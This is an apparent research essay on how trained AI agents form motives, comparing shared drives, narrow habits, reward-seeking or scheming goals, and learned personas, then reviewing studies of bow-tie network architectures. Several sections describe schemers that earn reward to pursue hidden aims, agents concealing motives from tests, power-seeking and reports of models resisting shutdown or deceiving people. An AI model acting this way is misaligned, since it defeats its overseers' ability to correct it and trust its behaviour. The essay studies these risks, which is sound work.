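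The definition of a shard covers both a link from "trash in view" to one arm movement and a concern for friends that hundreds of situations can bring out. The first is close to a reflex, while the second could pass all six tests for a drive. Shard theory has no mathematical rule for where one shard ends and the next begins, so calling something a shard doesn't tell us how broad it is.

Narrow shards can also become broader. In another of Turner's examples, someone who already runs away from wolves sees a bear and becomes afraid. Learning may then extend the existing response to large furry animals instead of adding a new rule for bears, because adapting existing concepts is easier. After enough such updates, a habit about wolves would become something like the state of alarm that makes a mouse hide from both hawks and foxes. Motives could therefore begin as shard theory describes and develop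 into the kind of drives that the shared-drive account describes.

The two accounts make different predictions only if most shards stay narrow. An agent with a separate habit for each obstacle should fail the tests for fan-in and fan-out, because a missing file and an expired password would activate different computations, each with its own response. Suppressing one habit would leave the others intact. A habit should also stop when its cue disappears, but not when the agent gets what it wanted. If a colleague repairs the program and tells the agent, but the old error message stays on the screen, an agent with a habit of responding to error messages will keep trying to repair the program.

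### A tangle of drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much darker conclusion from the idea that training produces a jumble of motives. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares training to evolution. The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book's central claim as being that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, evolution favoured people who left descendants, but those people turned out to like ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception.

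AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies this to an AI that gains more power over its surroundings than it had in training. The AI might find that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. It might also have an odd preference best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Its good behaviour up to that point would offer little reassurance. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same record.

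The sucralose example doesn't fit an agent made only of narrow habits. People like sucralose because they have a general response to sweetness, which extends to chemicals that didn't exist when the response evolved. An agent whose habits all depended on details of its training would be more likely to flounder in a new situation than to pursue a strange aim skilfully. Skilful pursuit requires motives broad enough to respond to new objects and flexible enough to use new means. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore fear something closer to a set of drives with the wrong objects than to a collection of reflexes.

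In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the view that a model's motives are what he calls a "complex tangle of strange alien drives". He argues that evolution could not give people the direct goal of spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, however, learns what helpfulness and honesty mean early in training, so such concepts are more likely to shape its motives. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, also points out that when current models misbehave, their aims are mostly recognisable, such as finishing the task. He adds that anyone who treats a model's strange failures in unfamiliar situations as evidence should also count its good behaviour there.

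Carlsmith then argues that safety may not require human-like motives. An AI that optimized the whole future for its own long-term aims would need those aims to be exactly right, but developers don't have to build that kind of AI. An AI that follows instructions only has to reject the opportunities to go rogue that it encounters, and a peculiar aversion to going rogue could achieve this as well as a human one. Similarly, image classifiers may be reliable enough to use even though they can be fooled by altered pictures that would fool no person.

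This reply depends heavily on one motive, an aversion to going rogue. The aversion has to respond to opportunities that look nothing like those in training, so a set of narrow habits would leave gaps. Carlsmith accepts that people will find it harder to predict how alien motives apply in a new case, and that an agent with some long-term aims may look for a harmful route that its aversions don't cover. Carlsmith writes that relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous", though it might work.

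### One goal and many means

An agent with a single final goal doesn't need drives for the things that help it reach that goal. It works out what would help in each situation, as a chess player wants to control the centre of the board only while that helps them win. The final goal might be reward, or something that has little to do with training.

AI 2027 gives the main argument that a trained agent will end up pursuing reward. If an agent pursues anything else, it will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then push it towards caring more about the score. An agent that understands its situation will get the most reinforcement by trying to get it. Humans are some evidence against this, since few people apart from drug addicts seem to live for their own reward signals. It is also unclear what a reward-seeking agent would do after training, when no more reward is coming.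 One suggestion is that it would do whatever would have scored well if training had continued.

The behavioral selection model, which the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen set out, puts reward-seeking and its rivals in one framework. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside the AI that influences its actions, including a trash-grabbing habit like the robot's. One way to measure a pattern's influence in situation *s* is to remove the pattern and see how far the probabilities of the AI's actions move:

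influence = KL( *π*<sub>removed</sub>(· | *s*) ‖ *π*(· | *s*) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if removing the pattern changes nothing. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

Mallen's example is a coding agent that earns reward for each test it passes, plus a score from a reward model, a separate model that rates its work. Predicting which motives training will favour takes three steps.

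1. Draw the chain of causes. The agent's actions affect the tests and the rating, which determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence a pattern will have once the company puts the agent to work, and that influence has further effects on the world.
2. Place a possible motive on the chain according to what it seeks, such as passed tests, reward or some distant effect on the world.
3. Ask whether an agent that pursued this aim competently would also cause training to strengthen the motive.

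Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each and a rating from a reward model worth up to five. One test contains a mistake, so correct software fails it. An agent that cares only about correct software passes nine tests and gets a rating of four, for a total of 13. An agent that also satisfies the faulty test and flatters the reward model can get 15. Training will favour the second agent even though the developers would prefer the first.

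Several kinds of motive can earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. Mallen places reward-seekers in a wider class, fitness-seekers, which also includes agents that want to keep their influence after training. A schemer wants something that its influence would later help bring about. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, it has a reason to score well now so that it can make them later. The remaining possibility is a kludge, a mixture of motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

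Developers could try to expose a reward-seeker by credibly offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out. An agent that wants to keep its influence should refuse, to avoid giving itself away. But an agent with the intended motives would refuse too, so a refusal provides little reassurance.

The score alone doesn't determine which of these motives training produces. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of motives, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Habits are quicker to act on, because the agent doesn't have to work out how each action serves a distant goal. Kludges do badly whenever training introduces a new kind of task, because they may have no motive that fits it, whereas a reward-seeker that can tell what will score well adapts at once.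 Developers might calculate reward in only a few ways, though, and then a few motives would be enough. If each of those motives covered hundreds of tasks, the kludge would look much like a set of shared drives.

We can't use the behavioral selection model to determine whether those shared drives exist, because it describes motives by their effects on behaviour, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to them. We could even use it to describe an agent as having a separate motive for every action it takes. Its predictions are also less reliable where the order of training matters. For example, an agent that gets caught cheating early on may never try it again, even if a subtler cheat would later have earned more reward.

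### Means that serve almost any end

According to the convergent instrumental goals thesis, certain intermediate aims are useful to a capable agent across a wide range of final goals. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) traces the thesis to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. The usual list includes staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged.

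Turner and colleagues later worked out mathematical conditions under which seeking power is the best strategy, because power keeps options open. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we assign values to the ten outcomes independently at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice for 90% of the goals drawn this way. But training doesn't draw goals at random, and an agent that had learned to accept being switched off might have one of the remaining 10%.

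Self-protection, which Omohundro called a "drive", is a means in the sense that matters here. The thesis also doesn't describe a motivational bow-tie, in which many cues lead to one state inside a single agent. A diagram of the thesis would look similar, with many final goals leading to self-protection, but those goals belong to different possible agents. Self-protection could be useful to almost every possible agent even if none of them had an internal state devoted to it.

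Fourie uses Aristotle to distinguish two ways an AI might come to gather resources. If it has a goal that it cannot reach without resources, gathering them is necessary as long as it has that goal. But training, users' requests and the surrounding software might combine by chance to make it gather resources that its goal doesn't require. The behaviour could look the same in both cases. Fourie calls the empirical evidence on instrumental goals limited.

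### Making the aim useless

Suppose a coding agent has learned to request extra computing time, and researchers want to know whether it wants the time for its own sake or only as a means. They tell the agent that the user has accepted its finished program and that unused time expires within the hour. If the agent wanted the time only for the program, it should stop asking.

An agent that keeps asking for computing time may have a drive for it, or merely a habit of filling in the request form. Disabling the form would help distinguish the two, because only an agent with a drive should then look for another way to get the time. Researchers could also grant the agent far more time than it asked for. That should reduce a drive, at least for a while, but a habit should continue as long as the form is there.

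The agent might keep asking because it doesn't believe the researchers. A better experiment would vary how useful the extra time is, from very useful to useless, and plot the number of requests against usefulness. If the agent wants time only as a means, its requests should fall to zero when the time is useless. Some requests should remain if it has a drive for time, but also if it doubts the researchers. They would therefore have to measure doubt separately, for instance with a probe for whether the agent expects to need the time.

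The test works worst for the most worrying aims. Researchers can make computing time useless for a particular program, but power and survival help with almost any goal, including goals the researchers haven't thought of. An agent that keeps seeking power after its task is finished could want power for its own sake or for some other goal.

Training can also turn a means into a drive. A schemer might pursue reward throughout training because reward helps it reach a distant goal. Since training never presents a situation in which it should stop, the machinery for deciding when to stop goes unused and may degrade, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. The same could happen with computing time or survival, and Carlsmith mentions this as one possible interpretation of experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. If it happens often, an agent that starts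 with one goal could end up with several drives.

### A character learned from text

A language model has to represent human motives long before any reinforcement learning. In a story where Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, the model can't predict what David will do without representing what he wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic argue that models learn to simulate many such characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant that answers users. They present this idea as a summary of what many others had already proposed. On this account, the assistant has motives in the way David does, and the character is the shared middle of the bow-tie.

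A strict version of the account treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. If *x* is a request and *y* the answer that developers reward, then

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character)

Suppose a model initially gives an 80% probability to the assistant being a patient tutor and 20% to its being a show-off. The developers reward an answer that skips the explanation, which a tutor would give 10% of the time and a show-off 50% of the time. Multiplying each character's initial probability by its chance of giving that answer yields 0.08 for the tutor and 0.10 for the show-off, so the show-off is now more likely, at about 56%. Other things show-offs do, such as refusing to admit mistakes, also become more likely, even though no training example involved a mistake. A small change in training can thus affect many kinds of behaviour through one character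 trait, which is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly hostile. They consider it too strong to say that training only changes which existing character is likely, because training also creates some internal features that the earlier model lacked.

Descriptions alone can change how a character behaves. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of Pangolin doing so. Rewarded habits alone don't easily explain this result, because there was no earlier German reply to strengthen.

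Some motives that models express are hard to explain by reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of a thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did.

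The model's talk of blazers and paperclips shows that it draws on human writing, but not that the character's motives guide its actions. The panic is more interesting because it coincided with worse play, though a hard stretch of the game could have caused both the panicky language and the bad reasoning. Changing the model's internal state while keeping the game the same would show whether the panic contributes to the mistakes.

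Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and they compare several pictures of what lies behind the character. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the character but has no aims of its own. In another, the network is like a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from fiction that wears the assistant as a mask and can take it off. An intermediate picture has a "router" that chooses among characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might change character whenever a user seemed bored. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, but the whole system would behave as if it did. A researcher who studied only the characters would miss the state that controls the switching.

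They also report an experiment that bears on these pictures. In a message to the model, a user offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes. Tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The researchers had the model continue the user's message from the point where the user announces the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many similar pairs of tasks, the model before assistant training gave the two results about equal probability.

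The assistant's preferences influenced the text even when the model was writing someone else's words. If the network had only predicted what a user would say, the coin should have been fair. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, that the model may have learned to write stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer, or that the network itself may have acquired the preferences. In all three cases, a preference depends less on the character than the simplest version of the account allows.

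Training would plausibly reuse characters instead of building new motives, because the characters already come with ways of pursuing many goals and the behaviour developers reward is behaviour that a helpful person might show. But reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go without studying human games, so more of it could make models less like characters. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice the character account getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly expanded this kind of training, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

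Changing an agent's role should help distinguish a character's motives from drives that reinforcement learning built. If an agent persists at obstacles because it is playing a determined programmer, asking it to play a bored clerk should make it give up sooner. A drive that doesn't depend on the character should still affect the agent's actions, even while the agent talks like a clerk. The character account also predicts motives that never helped with any task. An agent might become "tired" after a long session and cut corners, because people do.

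### Predictions on the six tests

The table gives each account in a pure form. A real agent could combine them, for instance by having drives while coding and playing a character in conversation.

| Test | Shared drives | Separate habits | One overall goal | Played character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Unlike cues raise the same state | Each cue activates its own habit | Unlike cues matter if they affect progress towards the goal | Unlike cues raise the same state if they would affect such a person in the same way |
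| Fan-out | One state changes many actions that serve the same end | Each habit changes one or a few actions | The goal changes any action that could serve it | One trait changes many actions, along with tone and self-description |
| Causal mediation | Suppressing the state weakens the response to all its cues | Suppressing one habit leaves the others intact | Changing the goal, or beliefs about what serves it, changes the behaviour | Changing the character changes the behaviour |
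| Persistence | The state outlasts its cue | The behaviour ends with its cue | Pursuit lasts while it serves the goal | The state lasts while the story supports it |
| Satiation | The state falls once the agent has what it seeks | The behaviour continues while the cue remains | Pursuit of a means stops once it is useless, but a goal such as reward may never be satisfied | The state falls when such a person would be satisfied |
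| Switch of means | The agent tries other actions, including unpractised ones | The agent tries only practised responses | The agent tries anything that serves the final goal | The agent tries what the character would try |

Four questions divide the accounts.

1. What makes a waist form? The case for shared drives relies on varied tasks to merge narrow responses into wider ones. If motives mostly stay in the contexts where reward strengthened them, variety will produce more habits instead.
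2. Do trained models have drive-like states? Researchers have found internal directions for emotions, for example, but these could be drives, parts of a character or only concepts.
3. How do such states carry goals into new situations? A drive follows any new cue that triggers it, while a narrow habit may not respond at all. An agent with one final goal will look for new ways to reach it, and a character will do what seems fitting for such a person.
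4. What do shared states do to steering? If many behaviours depend on one state, developers could change them all at once, but a mistake or an attack could do the same. With separate habits, they would have to find and change each one.

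## When training or evolution produces a narrow shared layer

The case for shared drives assumes that enough varied experience will merge many narrow responses into a few broad states. Simulations of evolution and studies of artificial networks help show when this happens. Variety alone isn't enough, because different situations also have to require the same mixture of responses. Even then, a network can produce all the right responses without a narrow shared layer, so the layer forms only if something else favours it.

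### How narrow a waist can be

*Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2015) studied the problem in simple layered networks. Each node multiplies each signal from the previous layer by the strength of the link that carries it, then adds up the results. The link strengths between two neighbouring layers form a table of numbers, or matrix, and the product of all the matrices gives the effect of every input on every output. The network succeeds when this product equals a goal matrix *G*, which lists the desired effects.

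Take the invented thirst example again, with two additions: a salt injection adds one unit of thirst, and each unit also adds 2 points of quinine tolerance. The goal matrix is then:

| | Deprivation | Dry food | Salt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Lever presses | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Quinine tolerance | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Every column is a multiple of (4, 10, 2), so the matrix contains one independent pattern and has rank one. It factors into a column times a row:

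*G* = (4, 10, 2)<sup>T</sup> × (3, 2, 1)

The T marks a list written as a column. The row holds the links from the three cues to a single middle node, and the column holds the links from that node to the three actions. For example, dry food sends a signal of 2 to the middle node, and the next link multiplies that signal by 10 to give 20 lever presses.

Now suppose that each cue should affect only one action. Deprivation should produce 12 millilitres of drinking, dry food 20 lever presses and salt 2 points of quinine tolerance, with zeros everywhere else. No column is a combination of the others, so this matrix has rank three, the maximum. A single middle node can't produce these effects, because if its activity leads to drinking without lever pressing after deprivation, it will do the same after dry food.

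In general, multiplying matrices never increases rank:

rank(*AB*) ≤ min(rank *A*, rank *B*)

A layer with *k* active nodes can pass on at most *k* independent patterns, so no layer can have fewer active nodes than the rank of *G*. If one set of cues and actions depends on hunger and another on thirst, the goal has rank two and needs at least two middle nodes, however many cues and actions there are.

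By the rank argument, a narrow waist can handle many cues if they call for the same few mixtures of responses. A new cue that calls for one of these mixtures adds a column to *G* without raising its rank, whereas a cue that calls for a new mixture may raise it. A coding agent could therefore handle a hundred kinds of obstacle through one state if they all called for the same balance of retrying, looking for another route and asking the user. It would need more than one state if some obstacles called for persistence and others for stopping.

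A low rank allows a waist but doesn't require one. In the thirst example, three middle nodes could each relay one cue unchanged, and the nine numbers in the table could be the links from those nodes to the actions. This is Miller's direct scheme, and it reproduces *G* exactly. Almost any randomly chosen links *A*<sub>1</sub> from the cues to three middle nodes also work, because the links *A*<sub>2</sub> = *GA*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup> from those nodes to the actions then produce the goal. Narrow solutions are therefore only a small fraction of the possibilities.

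### Mutations that multiply

To find out when evolution would reach the narrow solutions, Friedlander and colleagues simulated populations of 100 networks that started with random links. In each generation, the program copied every network, altered some of the links in the copies and kept 100 of the 200 networks, favouring those closest to the goal. They compared multiplicative mutation, which multiplies a link by a random number close to 1, with additive mutation, which adds a random number to it. They consider multiplicative mutation more realistic because biological mutations weaken existing interactions more often than they create new ones.

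In the main experiment, each network had five layers of six nodes. The researchers ran the simulation 3,000 times each for goals of rank one and two, 1,500 times for rank three and 700 times for full rank. They counted a node as active if removing it changed performance by more than 0.1%. With multiplicative mutation, the number of active nodes in the narrowest layer usually equaled the goal's rank, but it was higher in about 20% of runs. With additive mutation, it was higher in 94–97% of runs. Full-rank goals never produced a narrow layer.

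Multiplicative mutation keeps weak links weak. Doubling a link of 0.01 only raises it to 0.02, and a link of exactly zero stays at zero. Additive mutation can restore a weak link as easily as it can change a strong one. The waist usually formed in the middle layer, furthest from the inputs and outputs that every network had to keep.

Few real tasks have exactly repeated patterns, so Friedlander and colleagues also added about 1% noise to low-rank goals. The noise technically gave the goals full rank, but most runs still produced a waist as narrow as the original goal allowed. Such a waist can't reproduce the small differences that the noise introduced. This is useful if the differences really are noise, but a narrow waist may also lose an important exception, such as a rare obstacle that an agent should avoid.

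The type of mutation mattered less in a test with nonlinear networks, which received four pixels and had to answer four questions, such as whether the left and right columns both contained anything. Knowing whether each column contained anything was enough to answer all four. A layer with only two active nodes appeared in 75% of successful runs with multiplicative mutation and 45% with additive mutation.

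### Weak links at the start

Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, reproduced the main result and then varied the strength of the initial links. On their scale of overall network strength, the goal had a strength of 60. Networks that started at 0.01 formed a waist early on for every goal, including full-rank goals. The waist remained with a low-rank goal, but with a full-rank goal the middle layers later widened to six active nodes. Networks that started at 40 never formed a waist, whatever the goal's rank.

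The early waist forms because strong nodes grow faster than weak ones. Let *I* be the total strength of the links into a middle node and *R* the total strength of the links out of it. In a simplified version of the model with two middle nodes, both quantities initially grow at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = d*R*/d*t* = *cRI*

The constant *c* depends on the goal and the speed of evolution. If *I* and *R* start at the same value *x*<sub>0</sub>, each reaches *x*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *cx*<sub>0</sub>*t*) after time *t*. If one node starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, then by *ct* = 45 the stronger node has reached 0.2 and the weaker one only about 0.018, so a twofold difference has become elevenfold. Soon afterwards the network gets close to its goal and growth slows, so the weaker node stays weak. If the links start out strong, the network reaches the goal before the difference can grow this large.

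Whether a network has a waist also depends on the goals it evolved under earlier. Itoh and colleagues took networks that had evolved a waist for a rank-one goal and gave them a new full-rank goal every 1,000 generations. The waist survived for 10,000 generations, even though a single node can't match any of those goals exactly. When the goals changed from the start and the links were initially weak, networks formed a waist whatever the rank of the individual goals. Itoh and colleagues attribute this to the average of the changing goals, which acts like a rank-one goal. Training on tasks that change quickly might similarly favour responses the tasks share, but Itoh and colleagues did not train any agents.

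Enlarging the task can also narrow a network. Itoh and colleagues started some networks with strong links and a rank-one goal of ten inputs and ten outputs, and these networks did not develop a narrow waist. When they doubled the inputs and outputs after 1,000 generations, the middle layers shrank because the existing links were now weak compared with the larger goal.

Itoh and colleagues conclude that bow-ties may be a side effect of evolution rather than an adaptation, though they don't rule out selection for the advantages of a waist. Their experiments support this explanation for how a waist first appears. But the rank of a fixed goal still determines whether the waist lasts, so the study mostly adds a condition to the 2015 result. If the same holds for AI agents, a waist that appears early in training may disappear later, and finding one doesn't show that training selected it for its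 usefulness.

### Networks with only positive links

Mutation and selection are very different from how developers train neural networks. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) used backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each link contributed to an error. They didn't allow negative links between most layers, because long-range connections in the brain are mainly excitatory. They then counted the nodes whose activity varied noticeably between inputs.

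On a task with 100 categories, the input, hidden and output layers began with 500 nodes each. After training with only positive links, they had about 226, 153 and 499 active nodes. Without the restriction, all three layers kept about 430. The contrast was sharper for handwritten digits, where layers of 1,000 nodes ended up with about 380, 88 and 998 active nodes, compared with 805, 884 and 854 without the restriction. The narrower network was less accurate on new digits, scoring 92.6% while the unrestricted network scored 99.5%.

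Liu and colleagues trace the narrowing to the first errors in training. When all the links are positive, these errors tend to weaken most of the earlier links together. Many nodes become inactive, and training then stops changing them. In an odour-identification task, most of the narrowing happened before the hidden layer, leaving 62 active input nodes and 49 active hidden nodes. The output layer had 2,309 active nodes, but it had started with 2,500, five times as many as each of the other layers. This network looks more like a narrow channel that widens at the end than a bow-tie.

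The networks in language models use both positive and negative links, so this mechanism doesn't apply to them directly. The study also shows that the number of active nodes is a poor measure of how much information passes through a layer. The 100 categories depended only on the average of 50 numbers, so a single number could have distinguished them, but the hidden layer kept about 153 active nodes, many of which may have carried the same information.

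### How depth favours a few patterns

Ordinary training can produce something like multiplicative mutation without anyone building it in. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each link, or weight, in the direction that reduces the error. In a deep network, a signal passes through several weights in a row, so changing one has little effect if the others are close to zero, and weights on strong paths therefore change faster than those on weak ones.

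Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out the size of this effect for deep linear networks, in which every node just adds up its inputs. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If *σ* is the strength of a pattern in the network's overall matrix and *N* is the number of weight matrices, the pattern changes at a speed proportional to

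*N* × *σ*<sup>2 − 2/*N*</sup>

multiplied by how much a change in the pattern would reduce the error. Consider two patterns that would reduce the error equally, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01. With one matrix, they grow at the same speed. With two, the stronger pattern grows 10 times as fast, and with three, about 22 times.

Arora and colleagues tested this by training networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table of rank five. Every layer had 100 nodes, so nothing forced the networks to use fewer than 100 patterns. They still learned solutions with a few strong patterns and many weak ones. When trained on few entries, networks with three or four matrices filled in the rest more accurately than networks with two.

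The formula assumes very small training steps and a particular balance between the initial weights, which holds approximately when they are close to zero. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) showed in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* that, under some technical assumptions, training two matrices from almost-zero initial weights is equivalent to adding patterns one at a time until the data fit. With three or more matrices, the result depends less on the initial weights being extremely small, so it is more likely to matter in practice.

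Whether training favours low-rank solutions can depend on the size of the initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) contrasts training from very small weights with a regime in which networks show no preference for low rank. It proves that a deep linear network starting from very small weights first moves towards a rank-one solution. It also conjectures, with support from experiments, that the network then moves through ranks two, three and so on.

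Most real networks are nonlinear. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied networks whose nodes output zero whenever their total input is negative. They proved that when such a network starts with very small weights, the fastest way to begin learning uses nearly rank-one matrices in the deeper layers. The first few layers may need a higher rank, and the paper includes an example in which the first matrix has rank two. The guaranteed gap between the strongest pattern and the rest grows only with the fourth root of a layer's position, so it is just 50% larger at layer 81 than at layer 16. The theorem covers the start of learning, and what happens later in training is again a conjecture.

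### Weight decay and bottleneck rank

Developers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so penalizes the sum of the squared weights. In the thirst example, this sum can be as low as about 82 if the network sends everything through one thirst node. It is at least 131 if the network relays each cue through its own node, so weight decay favours a shared thirst signal. But splitting that signal across three identical thirst nodes can also give a sum of 82, so weight decay doesn't favour having fewer nodes.

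This could explain an odd result in the simulations by Itoh and colleagues. Penalizing the squared strength of links (weight decay) didn't encourage bow-ties, but penalizing their plain strength did, even when the networks started with strong links. The plain penalty is about 20 for one thirst node and about 34 for three identical ones. Itoh and colleagues counted nodes, and weight decay can produce a narrow signal without reducing the number of nodes.

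*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extended the idea of rank to nonlinear networks. Suppose a network computes a function *f* that can be split into two steps, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* reduces the input to *k* numbers and *h* produces the output from them. The bottleneck rank of *f* is the smallest *k* for which this is possible. For the network with four pixels and four questions, two numbers would be enough.

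Weight decay favors a lower bottleneck rank in deeper networks because each extra layer has to pass the bottleneck's numbers along. Passing on *k* numbers unchanged takes *k* weights of about 1 in each layer, which adds about *k* per layer to the weight-decay penalty. Suppose a network could compress its input to two numbers, with a penalty of 60 for the compression and expansion weights, or to six numbers, with a penalty of 20. With five layers in between, the total penalty is 70 for the narrow version and 50 for the wide one. With 20 layers, it is 100 for the narrow version and 140 for the wide one. A deep network with weight decay should therefore compress early, carry a few numbers through most of its layers and expand them near the end.

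Jacot proved that as depth increases, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a function, divided by the number of layers, approaches a value no greater than the function's bottleneck rank. Jacot conjectured that the two are equal. The proof applies to fully connected networks, in which each node receives input from every node in the previous layer, and training may not find the weights that minimize this sum. In one experiment, a network with 13 layers of weights learned a function of rank four from 500 examples, and the activity in its middle layers was approximately four-dimensional.

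A network that is too deep could in theory compress too far. A network can fit any finite set of examples through a single number, by giving each example its own place on a line and mapping that place to the right answer. Such a function has to change very sharply between neighbouring examples, so it becomes harder to represent as the number of examples grows. Jacot never saw training reach such a solution.

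Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, then proved that almost all the layers of extremely deep networks become approximately low-dimensional. The proof requires the weights to be nearly as small as possible for the function the network computes. The part about activity in the layers also requires a condition that large training steps help to guarantee. The proof allows more than one bottleneck. In experiments with a task of rank two, deeper networks generally found lower ranks, but training failed beyond 25 layers. Jacot often found networks with a higher rank than the task required, so we should expect some real networks to keep more independent signals than they need.

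Low rank can also appear without good performance. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) shows that once training with weight decay has converged, the weight matrices have low rank on average, regardless of how well the network performs. In its experiments, this happened even in networks that misclassified many examples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that stronger weight decay lowered rank, and that too much made the weights collapse towards zero, but notes that comprehensive evidence for larger networks is missing. A low-rank matrix in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned something its tasks have in common.

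When a low-rank network does fit its training data, the low rank can help it handle new examples. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, derived a guarantee in which the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to *WrL*<sup>2</sup>, where *W* is the network's width, *r* the rank of its matrices and *L* its depth, so halving the rank roughly halves that number. But such guarantees normally assume that new examples resemble the training data, so they don't usually cover goal misgeneralization, which happens when new examples differ from that data.

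### The Internet's hourglass

Competition between components can produce a waist without any pressure to compress a task. The Internet is the standard example. It runs over cables, optical fibre and radio and supports browsers, email and calls, but almost all of this traffic uses the Internet Protocol, a common set of rules for addressing and forwarding packets of data.

In *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (2011), Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis modelled how a narrow shared layer could evolve. A protocol in their model gains value from the protocols above that use it, and it dies out if a competitor with mostly the same users is worth much more. Protocols near the bottom are so general that they all serve nearly the same users and have similar value, so few of them die out. Protocols near the top are specialized and have few users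 in common, so they rarely compete. Protocols in the middle share enough users to compete and differ enough in value for one to displace the others, so few survive.

This explanation depends on protocols becoming more specialized from the bottom of the stack to the top. Friedlander and colleagues think this assumption makes sense for technology but not for biology. A trained network might have a similar competition, since a feature that many later computations use will receive corrections from all of them. But Akhshabi and Dovrolis didn't model gradient descent, so this is still an analogy.

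In *On the Hourglass Model* (2019), the computer scientist Micah Beck examined how much a shared layer should guarantee. One layer is weaker than another if it guarantees less. Beck proved that anything that can support the stronger layer can also support the weaker one, and that any application that can run on the weaker layer can also run on the stronger one. Weakening a layer therefore tends to let more technologies work beneath it but fewer applications above it. Designers who want a layer to spread widely should choose the weakest one that still supports the applications they need. The Internet Protocol, for example, doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive, so even unreliable radio links can carry it, and software at each end can request missing packets again.

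A shared internal state involves a similar trade-off. A state that registers only that something is blocking the task could apply to almost any obstacle, but it couldn't by itself determine whether the agent should retry or ask for permission. A more detailed state could guide more kinds of response but would apply to fewer obstacles. However, Beck's theorem is about specifications that people choose and doesn't predict which states training will produce.

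### A narrow signal in a wide network

Language models use transformers, which have no obvious narrow layer. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the "residual stream", that passes from layer to layer. This stream copies information forward automatically, which seems to undermine the argument about bottleneck rank. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) attributes networks' tendency to form a low-dimensional middle to the "cost of identity", a penalty for passing numbers on unchanged that residual networks don't have.

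Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, showed that some preference for low rank remains in residual networks. A residual network still needs one matrix to write the input into the stream and another to read the output from it, and weight decay penalizes both. For linear residual networks, Boix-Adsera calculated exactly which weights have the smallest total penalty. If weights in the inner layers are penalized lightly relative to those two matrices, the solution with the smallest penalty is the one with the lowest rank. If they are penalized heavily, it is the one that minimizes the total strength of all the patterns, which is a weaker pressure towards low rank. The result extends to nonlinear residual networks only for certain settings, and the proofs don't cover attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between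 words.

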